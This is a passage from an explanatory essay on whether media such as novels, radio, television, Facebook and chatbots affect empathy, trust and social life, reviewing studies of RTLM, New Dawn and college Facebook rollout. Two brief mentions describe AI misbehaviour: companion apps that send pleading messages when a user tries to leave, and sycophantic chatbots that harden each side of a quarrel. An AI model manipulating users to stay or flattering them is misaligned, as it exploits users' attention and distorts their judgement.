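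*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) posed a more serious challenge, using more accurate measures of both coverage and participation. Areas that RTLM reached were more likely to see violence begin immediately, but did not have significantly more participants. So there is now better evidence that the station hastened the killing than that it added tens of thousands of killers.

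These researchers studied prosecutions and dates, which do not show what listeners felt. RTLM may have destroyed listeners' sympathy for Tutsis. It may also have told men who already hated Tutsis, or wanted a neighbour's land, that they could now kill without being punished.

### A radio drama about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, a non-governmental organisation began broadcasting a soap opera called *New Dawn* on Rwandan radio. It followed two fictional communities through a land dispute, an attack and its aftermath. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fell in love and started a youth movement for peace.

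Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* reports a year-long trial with 480 people in 12 communities. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month, research assistants played four episodes to each community's participants as a group, because Rwandans usually listen to the radio together.

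The drama barely changed whether people believed its lessons. Listeners were no more likely than the comparison group to think that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it or that marriage between groups brings peace. But they became less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their group. A year of *New Dawn* would have lowered a 50 percent chance of giving that advice to about 40 percent. Listeners were also more willing to say that people should speak up when they disagree.

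Paluck interprets this as a change in perceived norms, meaning people's sense of what others do and what one ought to do. Norms and beliefs overlap here, because what a mother would tell her daughter about marriage partly reflects her own beliefs. Behaviour also changed. At the end of the study, each community received a stereo and had to decide how to share it and pay for batteries. Groups that had followed *New Dawn* disagreed more openly and cooperated more.

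Participants also said how far they imagined the thoughts or feelings of prisoners, genocide survivors, poor people and political leaders. *New Dawn* listeners scored about 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions, which are closest to a measure of self-reported perspective taking. Some listeners may have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted, but then they should also have endorsed the drama's lessons, and they did not.

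The trial had only six communities in each group, so one unusual village could shift the results. But it has an advantage over the experiments in which scattered people left Facebook or gave up AI, because whole groups heard the same story together and each listener could see how their neighbours reacted.

### What the cases have in common

| Medium | Who | What changed | Evidence of cause | Empathy measured? |
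|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 18th-century readers | Perhaps sympathy across classes | Timing and readers' accounts | No |
| Short passages of fiction | Participants in 14 experiments | Slightly better understanding of others | Mostly random assignment | Partly |
| Television | One Canadian town | Fewer community activities, more playground aggression | Before and after, with two other towns | No |
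| Television and radio | Over 600 Javanese villages | Fewer groups, lower trust | Mountains blocking signals | No |
| RTLM | Rwandan villages | Earlier violence, and perhaps more of it | Hills blocking signals | No |
| *New Dawn* | 12 Rwandan communities | Norms, cooperation and self-rated empathy | Random assignment | Yes |

RTLM and *New Dawn* both reached Rwandans by radio, but they pushed people in opposite directions. Television can also make people less tolerant of cruelty. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) found that after cable television arrived in Indian villages, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife. They suspect that the cause was the programmes, which often showed independent city women. Anyone who claims that a medium makes people crueller or kinder therefore needs to specify the content it carries.

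Media's effects on how people spend their time depend less on content. Someone who stays in to watch television misses the savings club whether the programme is about reconciliation or football. Of the historical evidence, this most resembles the recent fall in time with friends. Such effects don't require anyone to intend harm, and Java's broadcasters presumably didn't want school committees to close.

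When a medium's content affects a society, it matters who controls that content. The founders of RTLM belonged to an extremist movement that soon ran the government, and the broadcasts influenced listeners partly because they knew who was behind them. A charity's scriptwriters chose what happened in *New Dawn*. The company that sets a feed's ranking weights or trains a chatbot's model has similar control. Most of these companies are trying to make money, not promote genocide as RTLM did, but they can change what hundreds of millions of people see without telling them.

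The effects of media also depended on the audience. Research on Nazi radio cited by Danning found that anti-Semitic propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and backfired where there was little. VK seems to have increased hate crime in Russia only where nationalism was already strong. RTLM had weaker effects in villages where more people had been to primary school, possibly because they could read newspapers with different views. Media seem to have done the most harm where they showed people already inclined to violence that others agreed with them.

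### Why the same argument keeps returning

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from about 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Parents had good reason to think radio was greatly changing childhood, though many parents today would be glad to have a child who listened to radio plays.

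Amy Orben, one of the psychologists who doubt that screens do much harm to well-being, calls this pattern a Sisyphean cycle, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep rolling a boulder uphill. A new technology spreads, and people link it to whatever already troubles them about the young. Politicians win attention by promising to act, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because their field has no shared theory that carries over from one technology to the next. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on.

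The research goes through the same stages each time. Researchers first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and later ask which children, which content and whether troubled children seek the technology out. Film researchers had begun asking about age, sex and past experience by 1933, and radio researchers were looking at age by 1941. Social media researchers have only recently moved from counting hours to separating heavy use from compulsive use. Orben thinks it would be better to study what a technology lets people do, such as talk to strangers, because the findings could then carry over to the next product.

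The cycle wastes political effort as well as research. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his campaign helped bring in laws restricting them. Teenagers remained aggressive, and politicians had focused on comics instead of harder problems such as poverty.

### What past false alarms can and cannot settle

Some people use this history to dismiss present worries. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady calls fears about generative AI another "tech panic" and asks lawmakers to hold off on new rules until it passes. Past false alarms are a good reason to begin with doubt, especially about claims that a whole generation is addicted.

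But a panic can end even when the alarm was justified. Orben's own explanation is that people stop worrying about a technology because a newer one distracts them, not because research has shown the old one to be harmless. By the time Olken showed that television and radio were weakening village social life in Java, the public had long since turned from worrying about television to worrying about video games and the internet. Most people had got used to television, and those who grew up with it had no earlier life to compare it with.

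Critics also tend to predict the wrong harm. Opponents of novels feared debauchery, but Hunt's best guess is that novels made people more sympathetic. Much of the research on television concerned violence, but the clearest damage television did in Java was to neighbourhood associations. Those who now say phones and chatbots destroy empathy could be wrong about empathy and still be right that something valuable is being lost.

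Waiting for proof also has risks. Orben draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harm is plain, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. During the genocide, the commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda asked for someone to jam RTLM. The American defence department put the cost at about $4 million, and officials decided against it, partly out of respect for free speech and Rwanda's sovereignty. Few cases are that stark, but Orben takes Collingridge's argument to mean that decisions about new technology will always be gambles to some extent, because the evidence arrives too late.

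Today's products can also respond to each user individually, which broadcasts could not, so the precedents are an uncertain guide. Some companion apps detect when a user is about to leave and send messages pleading with them to stay. Products can also learn which subjects hold each user's attention. Personalisation might make a medium better at holding or persuading each person, but the older studies cannot show by how much. It also makes harm harder to spot. Anyone with a radio could hear RTLM's broadcasts, and a court later read the transcripts, but outsiders seldom see what a chatbot tells a user in private.

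Privacy might limit chatbots' effects on norms, however. The people who heard *New Dawn* listened together and knew that everyone else had heard it too, which may be why their sense of what was normal changed even though their beliefs did not. If two brothers each ask a chatbot about their quarrel, they get separate answers, and neither knows what the other was told. This is unlikely to create a shared norm, but if both chatbots are sycophantic, each brother may become more convinced that the other should apologise.

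## Would effects on individuals add up across a society, and would that matter?

Small effects on individuals could add up to a modest fall in a society's average empathy, but nobody has measured how far one person's loss of empathy spreads to others. Whether people would then behave worse depends partly on which kind of empathy fell. People who feel more concern for others tend to help more, though they also tend to be more partisan.

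### The arithmetic

Suppose half of a population uses a product that lowers each user's empathy by 0.1 standard deviations. The population's average empathy then falls by 0.05. But people also respond to those around them. If a man's friends stop asking about his life, he may stop asking about theirs. Suppose each fall in average empathy causes everyone, including non-users, to lose a further half of that amount. The first fall of 0.05 then causes another of 0.025, which causes another of 0.0125, and so on. The total approaches 0.1, twice the direct effect.

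In general, if a share *p* of people use the product, each user loses *d*, and each unit of change in other people moves a person by a further *m* (which must be below 1), then:

average fall = *p* × *d* ÷ (1 − *m*)

The values used here (*p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.1, *m* = 0.5) are only illustrative.

Few people would notice if a friend's empathy fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but the same fall across a society would have a proportionally larger effect on the number of people at the extremes. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of people start more than two standard deviations below the average. After everyone drops by 0.1, about 2.9 percent are below that cutoff. In a town of 100,000 adults, that is about 600 more people with very low empathy. The cutoff is arbitrary, though, because someone just below it behaves much like someone just above it.

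The result depends heavily on *m*:

| Effect of other people's change (*m*) | Average fall (standard deviations) | Share below the old line |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (people compensate for others' loss) | 0.03 | 2.5% |
| 0 (no effect) | 0.05 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.0% |

It also matters who loses empathy. If the same average fall of 0.1 standard deviations came from one person in ten losing a full standard deviation and everyone else staying the same, 3.6 percent would end up below the line. Harm confined to compulsive users could therefore push more people below the line than a mild loss shared by everyone.

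American students' scores for empathic concern fell by 0.65 standard deviations between 1979 and 2009, then mostly recovered. A fall of 0.1 is less than a sixth as large. It could easily go unnoticed among larger swings, and it seems unlikely to transform a society that has already been through them. To cause a fall of 0.65 with the same *p* and *m*, the product would have to lower each user's empathy by 0.65, far more than any trial has suggested.

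### What could make the total larger or smaller

Norms could make it larger. Zaki, in *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, cites experiments in which people who believed that empathy was common among their peers acted more empathically, even towards people from other groups. Seeing less empathy around them could likewise make people less empathic. The effect of others' behaviour could also grow as a habit spreads, since the first person to look at a phone during dinner seems rude but the fifth may not. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats *m* as fixed.

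The total effect would also include people who don't use the apps but have fewer friends available. A woman who never uses social media has nobody to play cards with if her friends spend their evenings on it. Some effects may build over years, for example if children who got little practice at settling quarrels become parents who can't teach their own children how.

Other responses would reduce the total effect. Zaki also cites research in which lonely people paid closer attention to what others were feeling, so some people who lost company might become more attentive. Someone whose friends are always distracted might look for company elsewhere, such as in a choir. People can also learn to use a product better or get bored with it. In Robert Kraut's study of families who got the internet in the 1990s, most of the early harm had faded after three years.

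### What trials within one society miss

In the example with *m* = 0.5, users lose 0.15 standard deviations of empathy, 0.1 from the product and 0.05 from the people around them. Non-users lose only the 0.05 from the people around them. A trial that compared the two groups would find a difference of 0.1. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to quit alone, but it leaves out the 0.05 that everyone lost. Because half the population uses the product, a researcher who multiplied 0.1 by the share of users would estimate an average loss of 0.05, half the true figure of 0.1.

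Comparing whole communities can reveal some of what such trials miss. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, did this with American colleges. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. The economists found the dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest arrivals. They combined these with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health, and in simplified form fitted this equation:

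poor mental health = *b* × (Facebook available) + college + survey date + error

As in the German study of attacks on refugees, the extra terms remove both lasting differences between places and changes that affected every place equally. Suppose depression rises from 24 to 27 percent at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 25 to 26 percent at one that doesn't have it yet. The first college's rise is 2 percentage points larger, and that difference is the estimated effect of Facebook.

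Because the survey didn't ask who used Facebook, the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who stayed off the site while their friends joined. Most students did join; by September 2005, there were 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates at the first 100 colleges.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on average. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising by 2 percentage points, from a base of 25 percent. So a change too small to notice in most students could mean 20 more cases of depression in every thousand students. The effect grew with time since Facebook's arrival, over periods of up to two and a half years. The economists think the main cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Part of their evidence is that the effects were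 larger for students likely to feel left out, such as those living off campus.

This is good evidence that a platform can affect a whole community, but the outcome was mental health, not empathy. It is also weak evidence about feeds ranked for engagement. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site then had no content feed or general photo sharing.

More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and the method also assumes that students' mental health at early and late colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. The economists checked this in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time. But even if the assumption holds, comparing colleges misses effects that spread from one to another. If students without Facebook heard less from school friends at colleges that had it, those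 students would be worse off too, and the estimate would be too small.

### Products that people use but wish away

A platform can also harm people who don't use it, and the fear of that harm can keep people on it. Suppose a student would want $40 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stayed. By the usual measure, Instagram is worth $40 a month to her, but some of that $40 may compensate her for being left out, which would happen only because her friends use it. If she would also pay $15 for everyone at her college, including her, to leave together, she would be better off if none of them used Instagram.

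*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram that had real consequences. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the economists counted the harm to non-users. The 2023 version reports that "large shares of active users" would prefer each platform not to exist.

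This weakens a common defence of addictive products, that people who were worse off would simply leave. It also suggests that trials in which people quit without their friends may underestimate the benefit of quitting together, because those who quit alone lose touch with what their friends are doing. The same problem could arise with AI if enough people took small requests to a chatbot instead of to friends. Someone who stopped using it might then find that their friends had got out of the habit of helping.

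However, the students' preferences don't show that either platform lowered their empathy. A student might want Instagram to disappear because it wastes her time or makes her envious. She might also be wrong about how she and her friends would spend their evenings without it.

### If people believe that empathy has collapsed

People might withdraw from one another just because they think others have stopped caring. The formula omits this because it starts with a real loss of empathy among users. In *Bridging the empathy perception gap fosters social connection* (Pei, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), Zaki's team at Stanford tested part of this idea by surveying 5,192 undergraduates over two years. Students estimated that 86.8 percent of their peers would help someone who was feeling bad, but 95.5 percent said they would do so themselves.

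As Zaki told CNN, students who saw their peers as less empathetic became lonelier over time, but the link was tiny (β = 0.04). Part of the gap between the two percentages may come from students exaggerating their own kindness, in which case their peers' lower estimate is more accurate.

Pei and colleagues then ran two experiments with first-year students, choosing at random which dormitories took part. In the first, students saw posters with figures such as "95% of Stanford students are likely to help others who are feeling down", and some attended a one-hour workshop. Two weeks after the workshop there was no difference, but after three months the students thought better of their peers and reported taking more social risks, such as talking to a stranger or admitting to a problem (0.39 standard deviations). They didn't spend significantly more time socialising.

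The second experiment, with 391 students, added phone messages. Some students received facts about their peers' kindness, some received prompts to be sociable, such as "Compliment a person you don't know yet", and some received both. Three months later, 46 percent of the students who received messages signed up for an event to meet new people, compared with 29 percent of those who received none. After four months they also named, on average, 0.44 more close friends, but that difference had disappeared by six months. Their general well-being never differed from the comparison group's.

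The results suggest that thinking better of others can lead people to approach them, though the second experiment can't separate this effect from that of being told to approach them. The researchers also argue that students must have been underestimating one another, since their estimates rose when they saw the figures. But students would probably have raised their estimates whether or not the figures were accurate.

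Political opponents misjudge one another too. In Lumer's article, Zaki says people on each side imagine the other as twice as hateful and four times as violent as it is.

Nobody in these experiments read stories about phones destroying empathy, so it isn't clear how much such stories discourage contact.

### Would less empathy make people behave worse?

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who later helped to make the case for empathic AI, argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people would often behave better if they relied less on affective empathy, or feeling what someone else feels. He objects only to this kind of empathy, and sees perspective taking as a tool that a good doctor and a con man can both use. He compares affective empathy to a spotlight. It makes people kinder to whoever is in the beam, but it picks out one person at a time, usually someone attractive, nearby or similar to them.

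Bloom's best example is an experiment by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson. People read about Sheri Summers, a dying girl on a waiting list for treatment that would ease her pain. Most wouldn't move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed it more, but people who had first been asked to imagine her feelings were more willing to move her up. Empathy can also make people more aggressive. Bloom's team described an invented atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and participants with more empathy were more willing to support a military response.

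Bloom would rather people relied on reason and compassion, or empathic concern. So even if Bloom is right, a society that lost empathic concern would be in trouble. Empathic concern is the part of empathy that fell most among American students before 2009.

David Vachon and colleagues pooled the research on empathy and aggression in 2014 and found a correlation of about −0.11, so Bloom also exaggerates slightly when he says that studies have found no connection. Even if low empathy caused all of that link, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in average empathy would raise aggression by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Charitable giving has a stronger link with empathy, with a correlation of about 0.25 in pooled research on some 75,000 people, but on the same assumption the same fall would reduce giving by only 0.025 standard deviations. A small change in average empathy should therefore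 produce an even smaller change in conduct, unless norms amplify it.

### Concern can take sides

Compassion isn't free of bias either. The political scientists Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2016 and found that those with more empathic concern disliked the opposing party more. People with the highest possible concern score were 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give that party the worst rating. In an experiment with students, those high in concern were more eager to silence a speaker from the other party, and more amused when a protester's sign hit someone who had come to hear the speaker.

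However, the highest and lowest levels of concern are more than five standard deviations apart. By the same estimate, a fall of 0.1 would change the share giving the worst rating by only about half a percentage point. Higher concern also went with more tolerance in daily life. People with the most concern were 32 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't mind at all if a relative married a supporter of the other party or a neighbour put up its sign.

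Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, repeated the research in the Netherlands, which has many parties and less hostility between their supporters. Among 1,258 voters, polarisation again rose with empathic concern, but it fell with perspective taking. In their experiment with 438 students, bias did not grow with empathic concern and shrank as perspective taking rose. Students with the highest scores were no keener to silence an opponent than an ally.

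Neither team changed anyone's empathy, so the results may only reflect that people who care a great deal about others also care more about politics. But the Dutch results suggest that if empathy fell across a society, the effect on political hostility would depend on which part of empathy fell.

### The case for empathy

Batson, whose experiment supplied Bloom's example, has spent decades gathering evidence for empathic concern. In a 1981 experiment, his team had women watch a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Some could leave if they refused, and others would have to keep watching. Someone who helps only to escape her own discomfort should leave if she can. The team led some women to see Elaine as similar to themselves, which was meant to increase their concern for her, and led others to see her as different. Yet among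 those free to leave, 91 percent of the women who saw her as similar offered to take the shocks, compared with 18 percent of those who saw her as different. Each group had only 11 women.

Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, concludes from 35 years of such experiments that concern for someone makes people want to help for that person's sake. This evidence is about feeling *for* someone. Batson knows of no evidence that feeling *as* they feel has the same effect, unless it leads to concern. Bloom and Batson therefore agree more than their reputations suggest. Batson also found that concern doesn't depend on similarity. Women who read about an injured student, child, dog or puppy felt least concern for the student, who was most like them. This shows that people can feel concern for very different creatures, but it hardly shows that their concern is impartial.

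More recent evidence is weaker. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated a 1986 experiment by Batson's group. People who felt more concern volunteered more, but the researchers' attempt to raise empathy had no measurable effect on volunteering, so it is less certain that lowering people's concern would make them help less.

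Zaki replies to Bloom that empathy's limits often come from people's motives. People avoid empathy when it would be painful, cost them money or help a rival, and they make more effort when they want to connect with someone. If so, they can also choose to empathise with people they would normally ignore. Zaki and colleagues found that people who believed empathy could grow were more willing to try, particularly when it was difficult. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, similarly argue that people can decide to imagine how someone feels, which allows reason to correct some of empathy's bias.

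People can direct their empathy, but they don't always do so. In Daryl Cameron's experiments, participants chose empathy only about a third of the time, even when no enemy was involved. Zaki and Cikara warn in *Addressing Empathic Failures* (2015) that groups in active conflict need more than the usual encouragement to imagine each other's feelings.

Reason and empathy may also work together. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 176 ordinary adults with 119 effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their donations, and 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists reported giving away 15.6 percent of their income, the organ donors 10.5 percent and the ordinary adults 3.7 percent.

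The effective altruists were generally better at reasoning and the organ donors more empathic, as Bloom's contrast might suggest. But reasoning and empathy each independently predicted helping strangers fairly and effectively, and people with both were often the most willing to do so. These results are evidence against the idea that affective empathy usually hinders helping distant strangers. They don't prove that either quality causes generosity, because Law and colleagues measured the qualities without changing them.

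Zaki accepts that principles should guide governments more than empathy does, but he thinks individuals gain from acting with feeling, partly because people feel closer to someone who helps them with empathy. This matters for Turkle's argument, which is mainly about friends and families. A hospital administrator should be fair to every patient, but it is reasonable for a woman to care more about her brother than about a stranger. Even between friends, Bloom would rather have calm compassion than shared distress. When Bloom's uncle had cancer, the uncle most liked the doctors who were respectful and honest and did not mirror his anxiety. Those doctors still had to pay attention to him, and Turkle thinks people lose that attention when a phone is always within reach.
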